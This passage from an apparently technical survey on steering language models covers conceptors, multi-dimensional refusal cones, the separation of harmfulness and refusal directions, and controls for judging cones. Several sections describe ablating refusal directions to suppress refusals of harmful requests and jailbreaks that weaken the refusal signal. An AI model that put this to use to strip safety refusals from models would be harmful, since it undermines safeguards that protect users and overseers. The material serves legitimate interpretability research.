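Directions in which the activations are large keep almost their full length, and directions in which they are small shrink towards zero. The complement, I − C, does the reverse by scaling each direction by 1 − γ, so it is a soft form of ablation.

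In the toy model, R has eigenvalue 8 along (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), 1 along each of the last three axes, and 0 along the remaining direction. The sum of the γ values is a soft count of dimensions.

| Aperture a | γ, working direction | γ, each of the last three axes | Soft dimension | Sum of first two numbers after I − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 2.39 | 0.4 |
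| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.97 | 0.0 |

With a = 0.3 the sum stays above the threshold of 2.2, so the behaviour survives. The soft dimension depends on the aperture as much as on the data. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* used an aperture of 10 and 200 sentences per concept, and found soft dimensions between 189 and 198 in three models. These numbers are close to the maximum of 200, so they mostly reflect the number of sentences. The measure was more useful for comparing layers. For most concepts, it correlated well across layers with how easily classifiers could detect the concept.

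The main practical advantage of conceptors in that paper was more stable text. Blending the original and filtered activations gave degenerate output in 13% of configurations, compared with 30% for a version of the difference in means and 58% for adding the average activation. Replacing the activation entirely steered more strongly but gave degenerate output in 38% of configurations. On 500 new prompts, Gemma 2 2B's text scored higher on sentiment with conceptors than without steering 68% of the time, compared with 56% for both baselines. For political leaning and depression, the advantage was only three or four points.

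The difference-in-means baseline was also unusual because it subtracted the average of neutral sentences from the combined average of positive and negative ones. It therefore pointed towards sentiment in general rather than towards either pole. The sycophancy study tested conceptors against the ordinary difference in means, and conceptors raised honesty by at most 4.0 points on average, compared with 8.2 for that method.

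A conceptor can't replace the addition test, because multiplying by C only rescales components that are already present. On the toy model's prompts without the behaviour, the first two numbers are 0 and stay 0 under any conceptor, whereas adding the working direction switches the behaviour on. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* argues that a conceptor can achieve any effect that addition can because its subspace contains most of the difference in means, but this doesn't follow.

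In October 2026, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, questioned whether the fitted matrix is what changes the behaviour. They studied a common form of the complement, which also uses the average activation m on prompts with the target trait and a gain β:

F(x) = m + β(I − C)(x − m)

With an aperture of 0.05 and a gain of 2, both taken from earlier work, no γ exceeded 0.17. The full map therefore multiplied every deviation from m by at least 2 × (1 − 0.17) = 1.66. All 21 maps, one for each of seven traits in three models, expanded every direction, although the complement is supposed to shrink some of them.

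Razdan and Balamurugan then removed C and kept m and β. Across 480 pairs of responses, the trait scores differed by about five points or less out of 100 in each of 12 settings, and the fitted matrix gave no consistent benefit. Most of the individual texts changed. These results apply to a small aperture. At an aperture of 2, every map shrank at least one direction, but there are no behavioural tests at that setting. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* also multiplies by C instead of its complement, so the finding doesn't apply to it directly, but the same control would be worth running there.

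Soft filtering doesn't erase information about the traits either. New classifiers averaged 89% accuracy at detecting them both before and after the filter. A method designed for erasure reduced this to 66% by removing one direction.

Like other variance methods, a conceptor fitted to one class of activations also has the problem of capturing everything that varies within the class. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) addresses this in robot-control models by cancelling directions that successful and failed runs share. About 1% of the dimensions remained, and steering with them worked better than adding the difference in means. That suggests several directions matter in those models, although the two methods also differ in how they change the activations.

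### What to report with a cone's dimension

A cone's dimension is hard to compare with other results unless the paper also reports:

- the cutoff for success, with the weakest sampled member and every edge scored separately under addition and ablation
- the success rate for ablating the best single direction and the whole span at each k, on the same prompts, so that readers can estimate the steering dimensionality
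- the share of variance in the paired differences that the first few components explain, with and without centring, and the threshold for any count
- the overlap of the cone's span with the difference in means, with an SVD subspace of the same size and with a cone from a second training run, next to the value expected by chance
- the effect of ablating random directions that remove a similar amount of the activation
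- the exact intervention, including layers, token positions, strength and any centring or rescaling

A looser limit on side effects allows stronger interventions, which could make more directions pass. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a procedure that would suit cones. It selects the layer on validation prompts, chooses the strength that changes the behaviour most without exceeding a fixed loss of capability, and freezes both before the final test.

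The basis vectors, with their signs and layer, are the most useful thing to publish. Anyone with access to the model could then compute the overlaps and test new mixtures without repeating the search.

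## Finding out what each dimension stands for

Neither Wollschläger and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues could say what the individual basis vectors of their cones mean. In a refusal cone, one basis vector might stand for recognising harm and another for a habit of apologising, or they might be arbitrary directions that happen to control refusal.

### Why a trained basis may have no meaning

Suppose that, in some plane, a direction controls a behaviour whenever it lies within 60 degrees of a vector w. This working region is 120 degrees wide and a two-dimensional cone takes up 90, so the cone can turn by up to 15 degrees either way. A search could return edges at 45 degrees on either side of w, or at 30 degrees on one side and 60 on the other. If all these directions work equally well, every such pair of edges has the same loss, and the random starting vectors determine which pair the search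 finds. A five-dimensional cone has more freedom because it can turn in ten independent ways within its span.

An edge would have its own meaning if its effects differed from its neighbours' in something other than the trained behaviour. For example, adding one edge might produce refusals that cite the law, while adding another produces refusals that cite the model's own limits. Directions between them would produce a blend of the two, and rotating the basis would make the distinction less clear. The search should also find a meaningful edge again when it starts from different random vectors.

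### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues worked in the opposite order, starting with kinds of refusal that people can already name and computing a direction for each. Six of their 11 kinds concern safety or content rules, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that are beyond the model's abilities or that treat it as a person, and two cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last covers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

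Each direction is a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that don't. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds had cosines of only 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling noise can't explain this, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95. The directions for the safety kinds and the dangerous-sounding requests formed one group, and those for the other four kinds formed another. The kinds also differ in topic, so the angles may partly reflect what the requests are about.

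The best evidence that adding any of the directions has much the same effect comes from Llama 3 8B at a moderate strength, before refusal rates approach 100%. Without steering, the model refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. The 11 directions raised the first figure to between 46% and 60%, and the second to between 30% and 34%. (Elsewhere the paper gives both starting rates as 50%.)

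The paper's main comparison uses much higher strengths, at which most directions make the models refuse nearly everything, so similar refusal rates there are not very informative. The directions also differ in how strongly they act. At one intermediate strength in Gemma, they made the model refuse between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts.

The directions differed more in the reasons the steered models gave for refusing. For each direction, a judge model sorted the responses to 25 harmful prompts by the reason given. The table shows the most common category and its share of the responses.

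| Direction computed from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Requests with no definite answer | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
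| The other seven kinds | Safety, 56–100% | Safety, 68–92% | Safety, 96–100% |

The pattern is clear in Gemma. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it refused harmful requests by explaining that it is an AI and can't act in the world. The pattern is much weaker in Llama. In all three models, the seven directions in the bottom row mostly produced the same reason for refusing, so the 11 distinct directions give only two or three styles of refusal.

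Ablation separated the kinds better. Ablating the direction for one kind usually had little effect on refusals in a pool of all 11 kinds, with a few exceptions in Qwen. By contrast, ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of the kinds suppressed most refusals in all three models.

Geometry explains part of this difference. If 11 directions all have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each of them. Ablating one kind's direction leaves 75% of another kind's signal, whereas ablating the average leaves 45% of every kind's signal.

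These results suggest that a cone search is biased against directions with specific meanings, since a direction tied to one kind of refusal can't be an edge of a general refusal cone. Training may therefore favour directions like the mixed one, and the edges may differ mainly in style.

Even a direction that seems to stand for one kind of refusal may depend on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that the directions for refusing harmful requests were similar across tasks, but those for wrongly refusing harmless ones varied between tasks such as translating an alarming sentence and judging its sentiment. The main dataset contained only 48 wrongful refusals, all from these two tasks, though a later extension covered 12 tasks.

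### Shared features and specific ones

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few vectors, called features, chosen from a long learned list. There is more reason to think its features are meaningful than a cone's axes, because rotating the features would usually increase the number needed for each activation. For instance, the activations (3, 0) and (0, 2) each need one feature if the features lie along the two coordinate axes, but two if the features are rotated by 45 degrees. The losses used to train a cone don't favour particular axes in this way.

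Joad and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders to look for features behind the 11 directions. For each kind of refusal, at each of three layers in Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. A smaller number appeared in only some lists and matched particular styles or subjects, such as short "I don't understand" replies or legal disclaimers.

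This shared core would explain why adding any of the directions has much the same effect on refusal rates. But the long lists may exaggerate the overlap. The ranking uses a single token position, where few features are active, so many lower-ranked features may hardly distinguish the two groups of prompts. If many of them were tied at zero, a fixed tie-breaking rule would put the same ones in every list. The overlap among the top 10 or 50 features would be more informative.

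The steering experiments avoid this problem because they use only the top ten features for each kind. Adding the average of those ten vectors raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, as before, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

Naming the features was less successful. GPT-4 labelled each one after reading the 20 prompts that activated it most, and the label depended on which set the prompts came from. One feature was labelled as requests with missing input when the prompts came from the combined data, as malware and doxxing when they came from a set about crime, and as transcribing attached media when they came from a set about unsupported requests. A label for a cone's edge could also change with the test prompts.

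### Judging harm and declining

A model might refuse because it has judged a request to be harmful, or because something makes it start its answer with an apology. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for these two causes at different positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. Removing those markers made models refuse harmful requests much less often, which suggested that the refusal forms there.

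The next test used harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it wrongly refused. At the end of the request, activations for the answered harmful requests resembled those for refused harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for answered harmless requests. Activations for the refused harmless requests shifted the other way, from resembling those for harmless requests to resembling those for refused ones. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one the model's decision.

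Taking a difference in means at each of the two token positions gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for a similar pair in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. These low cosines are weak evidence that the models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, because directions taken from different token positions might differ for other reasons.

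Adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so the ordinary addition test can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore described the user's request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model would answer "Certainly" if it recognised harm and "No" if it was refusing.

| Request | Unmodified model | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
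|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse an ordinary harmless request, but answer "Certainly" when asked whether a request is harmful. A direction that only promoted refusal words could not produce both effects.

The evidence on the refusal direction is less conclusive. Zhao and colleagues infer that it leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because the answer for harmless requests stays "No". But the direction also turned "Certainly" into "No" for harmful requests, so it probably promotes the word "No". It could therefore have made a harmless request seem harmful to the model and still produced "No". Using arbitrary letters as answers, as in the proposed test for truth cones, would distinguish the two explanations.

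In the comments on a forum post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal tokens directly. The direction may therefore represent less than the name "refusal" suggests.

Other results support the idea that models represent harm separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal in Qwen2 to build a detector that caught 75% of harmful prompts disguised with persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect harmful prompts, caught 17.8%. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal and leave the harm signal largely intact. *HARC* (2026) found harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but reports that some jailbreaks suppress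 the harmfulness direction instead.

Refusal may itself have several components, even at the end of the prompt. In an appendix, Joad and colleagues compare refused with answered requests, separately for harmful and harmless ones. Each comparison holds harm constant, so the two resulting directions should nearly coincide if this position encodes only the decision to refuse. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.28. The direction for harmless requests was less stable across samples, and refused requests may differ from answered ones in other ways, but both effects would have to be large to explain such a low value.

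A harmfulness direction and a refusal direction could both be edges of one cone. If a model refuses because it has recognised harm, ablating either direction should suppress refusal and adding either should induce it. The two would not be representationally independent, because removing the harm signal would also weaken the refusal signal that depends on it. To test whether a trained cone has such edges, an experimenter could add each edge in turn and ask the model whether a request is harmful, with arbitrary letters as the answer options.

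An edge that changed the answer might still stand for only one type of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. A study of Olmo 3 7B also found that the harmfulness directions for different kinds of harm did not converge during training.

### Labelling vectors by their effects

The methods so far start with a meaning and look for a direction that fits it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, from September 2026, starts with unnamed vectors and labels them by their effect on the model's text. The procedure has five steps:

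1. Record activations while the model processes responses from two datasets, such as medical answers and everyday ones, and pair each activation from the first with the most similar one from the second.
2. Subtract the second activation in each pair from the first, which gives a large set of individual steering vectors.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on these vectors.
4. Add each feature's vector to the model while it answers ten general instructions, and have a stronger model, GPT-5.4, compare the answers with unsteered ones and describe the difference.
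5. Steer with each vector on 128 new instructions, have a judge model score how well the label fits each answer, and discard vectors whose labels fit poorly, duplicate another label or have nothing to do with the first dataset.

The paper calls the results basis vectors, but they need not be orthogonal or even linearly independent. In two models, with two datasets and two layers each, two to seven of the 16 vectors remained. The medical vectors had labels such as "Cell-signaling and gene-regulation terminology", and one only made the model use the word "patients" often.

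A judge named the main change in each steered answer, to test whether each vector had a consistent effect. In seven of the eight settings, the names were more alike for the individual vectors than for the difference in means. Filtering accounts for part of this advantage, because it also made the names more alike for randomly chosen steering vectors.

Replacing the sparse autoencoder with SVD gave similar consistency scores but different labels. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, SVD produced one usable vector for unsafe text, labelled with the word "online". The autoencoder produced four, for disruption, emotional manipulation, hacking and explosives. Both sets of vectors came from the same activations, so a clear label is not evidence that a model uses that axis.

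### Labelling the edges of a cone

A cone already comes with its vectors, so the experimenter could skip the first three steps and label the edges directly. But the comparison in the fourth step needs to change, because every edge of a refusal cone makes the model refuse, and comparing steered with unsteered text would label them all "refuses". The judge should instead compare texts steered along different edges, at strengths that produce about the same refusal rate, so that a difference in strength isn't mistaken for a difference in meaning.

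True/false judgements are harder to label because the judge has to rely on the model's explanation of a one-word answer, and that explanation may be a rationalisation of an answer caused by steering. If steering along one edge made the model invent geographical facts, and steering along another made it claim the question was a trick, the labels might describe two kinds of rationalisation rather than two parts of the model's judgement.

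A label based on what adding an edge does may not describe what ablating it does. For example, adding an edge might make refusals more apologetic, while ablating it mainly affects requests about medicine. Each edge therefore needs a second description, based on the prompts whose answers change when it is ablated.

It is also risky to label an edge by the prompts whose activations lie furthest along it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that a direction which detects a concept well can induce the opposite when added.

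A judge model will probably report some difference between any two sets of texts, so its labels need a further check. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* relies on judges for the labels, the scores and the final selection, and has no human labels for comparison. One way to check the labels is to give them to a fresh judge, along with some new steered texts, and ask which edge produced each text. With five edges and 100 texts, guessing would get about 20 right, and more than 28 would be unlikely by chance.

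A high score would show that the edges have recognisably different effects, but the same could be true of any five orthogonal directions in the span. The experimenter should therefore rotate the basis at random, keep only the rotations for which every member of the cone still controls the behaviour, and label the new edges too. If the judge matches texts to the rotated edges just as well, the original edges are only one of many equally good ways to divide up the span.

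## What a successful cone does and does not show

A cone of several dimensions can pass its tests even in a model that uses only one direction, as two toy models invented for illustration show. Passing the tests therefore does not establish that the model itself represents the behaviour in several dimensions.

### A cone around one direction

Suppose a model shows a behaviour whenever the component of its activation along one unit vector g is large enough, and nothing else matters. Take three unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ that have no effect on the output and are at right angles to g and to each other. Four edges can then share g equally:

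b₁ = ½(g + u₁ + u₂ + u₃)

b₂ = ½(g + u₁ − u₂ − u₃)

b₃ = ½(g − u₁ + u₂ − u₃)

b₄ = ½(g − u₁ − u₂ + u₃)

These edges are orthonormal, and g is the centre of their cone. Each edge has a cosine of 0.5 with g (1/√k for k edges), the lowest of any member of the cone.

Every member therefore passes the addition test at twice the strength g needs. If the text stays fluent at three times the strength g needs, a nine-dimensional cone also passes, even though eight of its dimensions do nothing.

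In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that real models have many such idle directions. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness, using a difference-in-means vector v. They then steered again after adding to v a random unit vector orthogonal to it. The trait scores differed by only 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

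The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems from these numbers. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not rescale v to length 1. If v had length 5, the added vector turned it by only 11 degrees, whereas the edges of a four-dimensional cone are 60 degrees from the centre. The scores would also agree if steering had little effect. In Llama, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave nearly the same scores, which is hard to explain if either had a strong effect.

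Ablation is a stricter test of the toy cone, but only if the activation has no other large component. In that case, ablating an edge removes only a quarter of the activation's component along g.

### Ablating what every prompt shares

Now suppose that activations also contain a large component along another unit vector m, at right angles to g, and that this component is the same on all prompts. It might reflect the prompts' format. The activation is x = 1·g + 10·m when the behaviour is present and x = 10·m when it is absent.

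The direction r = 0.1g + 0.995m is 84 degrees from g. Its dot product with x is 10.05, nearly all of it due to m. Ablating r subtracts 10.05 × 0.1 = 1.005 from the component of x along g, reducing it from 1 to about 0. Ablating r therefore removes the behaviour completely, even though r is almost orthogonal to g.

Mean-centred ablation, the correction that Marshall and colleagues proposed, avoids this. It measures the component relative to the average activation μ₀ on prompts without the behaviour:

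x → x − r rᵀ(x − μ₀)

In the toy model, μ₀ is 10m, so the shared part cancels. The table compares several directions in the plane of g and m.

| Cosine of r with g | Component along g after plain ablation | After mean-centred ablation | Strength needed to add 1 along g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −3.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 20 |

The retain loss can miss the problem in two ways. If m comes from the format of the true/false questions, everyday instructions don't contain it, so ablating r changes very little on them. If all prompts contain m, ablating r on an unrelated prompt removes most of m and moves the component along g from 0 to −0.99. But the output stays the same if later layers don't use m and treat negative values along g as zero. A real transformer rescales its activations, so removing nearly all of an activation would probably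 affect the output, though milder cases would be harder to notice.

Addition limits the damage because, at a strength of 1 (the length of the difference in means in this model), r adds only 0.1 along g. An experimenter would need ten times that strength, which would also double the component along m.

The problem can still occur with addition. Suppose the behaviour appears when the component along g is above 0.3, and we build a four-dimensional cone around 0.8g + 0.6m, with three idle directions as before. The table shows the component along g after each intervention.

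| Intervention | Edge | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Addition at strength 1, prompt without the behaviour | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Plain ablation, prompt with the behaviour | −0.36 | −4.44 |
| Mean-centred ablation, prompt with the behaviour | 0.84 | 0.36 |

All other members fall between the edge and the centre, so every member passes both standard tests and fails the mean-centred one. Without the shared component, the largest cone at this threshold would have one dimension.

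The truth cones are more exposed to this problem than the refusal cones, because Yu and colleagues report only ablation results. In Gemma 2 9B, the later edges are almost exactly orthogonal to the difference in means. True and false statements therefore have the same average component along each of them at the layer and token position where that difference was computed. Plain ablation removes this shared component. Mean-centred ablation at that layer and position would be an informative test, because it would leave the average activation for true statements unchanged. If answers still flipped, the cause would have to be differences between individual statements or effects at other layers.

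The same cosines make the simpler toy model unlikely for Gemma 2 9B, at least if g is the difference in means. In Gemma 2 9B, the centre of a cone with two or more edges has a cosine of at most 0.16 with the difference in means.

### Activating a dormant pathway

A trained direction can also work by activating a part of the model that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates this with a network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output equals x and comes entirely from the third number, because the first is not used and the second is always zero.

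Ablating the equal mixture of the first two axes gives (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output zero. Ablating the third axis also makes the output zero, and adding either direction raises it. For positive x, ablating any mixture of the two directions brings the output to zero or below. They therefore form a two-dimensional cone, even though the network normally uses only one route.

The paper found similar directions in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. The team trained a direction in one MLP layer so that copying the activation's component along it from another prompt would change the answer. Copying this component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the layer's whole activation slightly increased that preference. After the team removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output,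 the reduction fell to 13.5%.

The team tested on new names, objects and sentence templates, but this did not expose the problem. They also found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. An intervention can therefore succeed on held-out prompts even if the model's training never gave the direction a role.

Directions in the residual stream, where researchers look for cones, seem less prone to this. A direction the team trained there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% after a similar removal. All updates at a token position pass through the residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass the intervention. The team also found no residual-stream direction at that point that leaves all later components unaffected. This suggests the idle directions Venkatesh and Kurapath describe are at best approximately idle.

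The protection is weaker for ablation, which sets the component to zero. Zero may be far from any normal value, whereas copying uses a value the model produced on another prompt.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third axis of the toy network, the one route that everyone agrees is real. Most of this axis lies in the part of the space that the output ignores. Removing that part left only 20% of the effect, so the test can reject a genuine direction. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's final answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

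Their objection to the test is convincing, but it leaves the practical problem for cones unsolved. An intervention on a dormant direction may control the output without revealing how the model produces the behaviour when there is no intervention. A simple check is to compare the average component along each edge on prompts with and without the behaviour. If the two averages are 10.05 and 9.95, as for r in the toy model, moving both to zero is a much larger change than the 0.1 difference the model itself produces.

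### Hundreds of orthogonal directions

Orthogonal directions with the same effect can be easy to find. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started from one vector that made Qwen1.5 1.8B write code when added at layer 8. Each new vector had to reproduce the original's effect on the activations at layer 16 while staying orthogonal to all earlier ones. About 800 of these vectors, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, made the model write code. The vectors were trained on a single prompt but also worked on others.

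The original vector had length 7, while the new ones needed a length of about 20. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, they no longer produced code. The average of the first 20 vectors was also too short to work, since averaging 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length 20/√20, or about 4.5. The average did produce code after rescaling, so its initial failure is not evidence that the vectors can't form a cone.

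A single direction g could explain these results only if a small component along g were enough to produce code. The squared cosines between g and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so with 800 directions the typical cosine is at most 0.035. A vector of length 20 along one of them would then add only about 0.7 along g. If g were the whole explanation, a vector of length 0.7 along g, a tenth as long as the original vector, should also produce code. If it didn't, later layers would have to turn different inputs into similar outputs in some non-linear way.

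The project tested only addition, so it did not establish an 800-dimensional concept cone. It does show that many orthogonal directions can satisfy half of the definition, especially when nothing limits their length. The conditions for the refusal cones are stricter, because their strength is fixed and they must also pass the ablation test.

Cai and colleagues trained a series of orthogonal vectors, and later vectors lost effectiveness faster in smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues reported a similar trend for refusal cones, so it may be a general property of trained steering vectors. The effective directions also lay mostly outside the subspace where activations vary most. Such directions can still carry a small but important signal, though their effectiveness doesn't show that they do.

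### One vector with four effects

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) challenges two assumptions behind much steering research: that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

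Cone training guards against unrelated behaviours caused by mixing directions better than against those caused by changing the strength. The sampled loss covers mixtures of the edges, so training would penalise a mixture that produced an unrelated behaviour. But the losses use a single strength, α, and the later tests at other strengths in Gemma 2 2B scored only refusal, so they wouldn't detect an unrelated behaviour.

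Hewitt's vectors also show that gradient descent can fit four unrelated tasks onto one line, so a cone for one behaviour may reflect the search more than the model's own representation. A control experiment could measure this by training directions whose ablation makes the model answer "blue" instead of "No" to true statements. Removing a truth signal would not by itself make the model answer "blue". If this search found cones as large as the original one, flipping "Yes" to "No" would be poor evidence that the ablated directions represent truth.

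One could object that optimised vectors are too unnatural to reveal much about ordinary representations. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, and that trained vectors often steer better. Anyone who distinguishes natural from unnatural vectors should therefore define naturalness precisely. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly, so the results are a reason to test a cone at several strengths rather than assume it will fail.

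### Why members succeed on different prompts

In the toy models, only the component along g matters, so two directions at the same angle from g work equally well. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, from May 2026, proposes that this fails in real models because concepts overlap. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, their directions can't all be orthogonal.

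The hypothesis describes the region around each prompt as a cylinder whose axis runs from the current activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector usually deviates from this axis, and the most important deviations lie in a plane perpendicular to it. Deviations in some sectors of the plane help activate the concept, while those in other sectors delay or suppress it. The sectors differ between prompts, and the paper argues that the axis and the steering vector aren't enough to predict them.

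To test this, the team gradually removed the part of each steering vector perpendicular to the prompt's axis, for 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Keeping more of that part made the concept appear at lower strengths, but the text also broke down at lower strengths. Removing it also shortened the vector, so total strength may account for some of this effect. In Gemma, prompts with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034), which fits the claim about unpredictable sectors but could have other causes.

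If the hypothesis is right, it offers another explanation for a result about refusal cones. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several members of a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the best one for each prompt. With few samples, this suppressed refusal more often than ablating one direction and randomly sampling several responses. They suggest that the members capture complementary aspects of refusal. The members could instead share one refusal direction and differ in how their other components interfere with each prompt.

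To separate these explanations, the experimenter could keep each member's component along the best single direction and replace the rest with a random vector of the same length, orthogonal to that direction. If the modified members also succeeded on different prompts from one another, the original result would not be evidence of complementary mechanisms.

### What existing tests already answer

Wollschläger and colleagues trained on requests from one collection and tested their cones on another. They tested single trained directions on two further datasets. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was 79.9% on JailbreakBench, 80.5% on StrongREJECT and 69.5% on SORRY-Bench, so these directions are clearly not just overfitted to their training prompts. But new prompts can contain the same shared component and the same dormant pathways, so held-out data doesn't address explanations based on either.

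Testing whether a direction is representationally independent of the difference in means addresses a different part of the question. If a direction works because it contains a share of that difference, ablating the difference also weakens the direction's expression, which the test detects. The test would also detect r = 0.1g + 0.995m, because ablating r removes the component along g. It can still miss directions that carry only a constant component, and the edges of the refusal cones have not been tested this way.

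Joint ablation adds evidence that the difference in means doesn't fully explain refusal in Gemma 2 2B, but it doesn't establish that refusal has separate mechanisms.

### A checklist for judging a cone

The controls below address the remaining explanations. The first four need no new search for a cone.

| Control | What to do | Result that weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random bases | Test cones with random orthonormal edges, ablating components of similar size | Random cones suppress the behaviour nearly as often |
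| Cone around one direction | Put the best single direction at the centre and fill the other dimensions with random orthogonal directions | This cone does as well as the trained one at the same k and α |
| Mean-centred ablation | Restore the average level from prompts without the behaviour, separately at each layer and position | Members that passed plain ablation now fail |
| Several strengths | Add every edge and a sample of mixtures at, for example, ¼, ½, 1 and 2 times the training strength, and read the text | The effect appears only near the training strength, or another behaviour replaces it |
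| Arbitrary target | Repeat the search with an unrelated answer such as "blue" | The search finds an equally large cone |
| New datasets | Change topics, wording and answer format, and include reversed questions for true/false judgements | Success depends on the original format |
| Repeated runs | Train at least five cones for each k from different random starts, and report the weakest members of all of them | The dimension changes from run to run |

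Comparing the trained cone with a cone built around one direction is the most direct test of whether the extra dimensions matter. For k = 4, an experimenter can build the comparison cone from the formulas for b₁ to b₄, using random directions for u₁, u₂ and u₃. Both cones should go through the same addition and ablation tests. If the trained cone does better only under plain ablation, a shared component is a likely reason. If it also does better under mean-centred ablation, ablating its edges removes more of what distinguishes prompts with the behaviour from prompts without it.

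Mean-centring can introduce a new bias if the averages are taken over the wrong prompts, such as true and false statements that differ in length. The experimenter should match the two sets and compute the averages on statements that are not in the final test.
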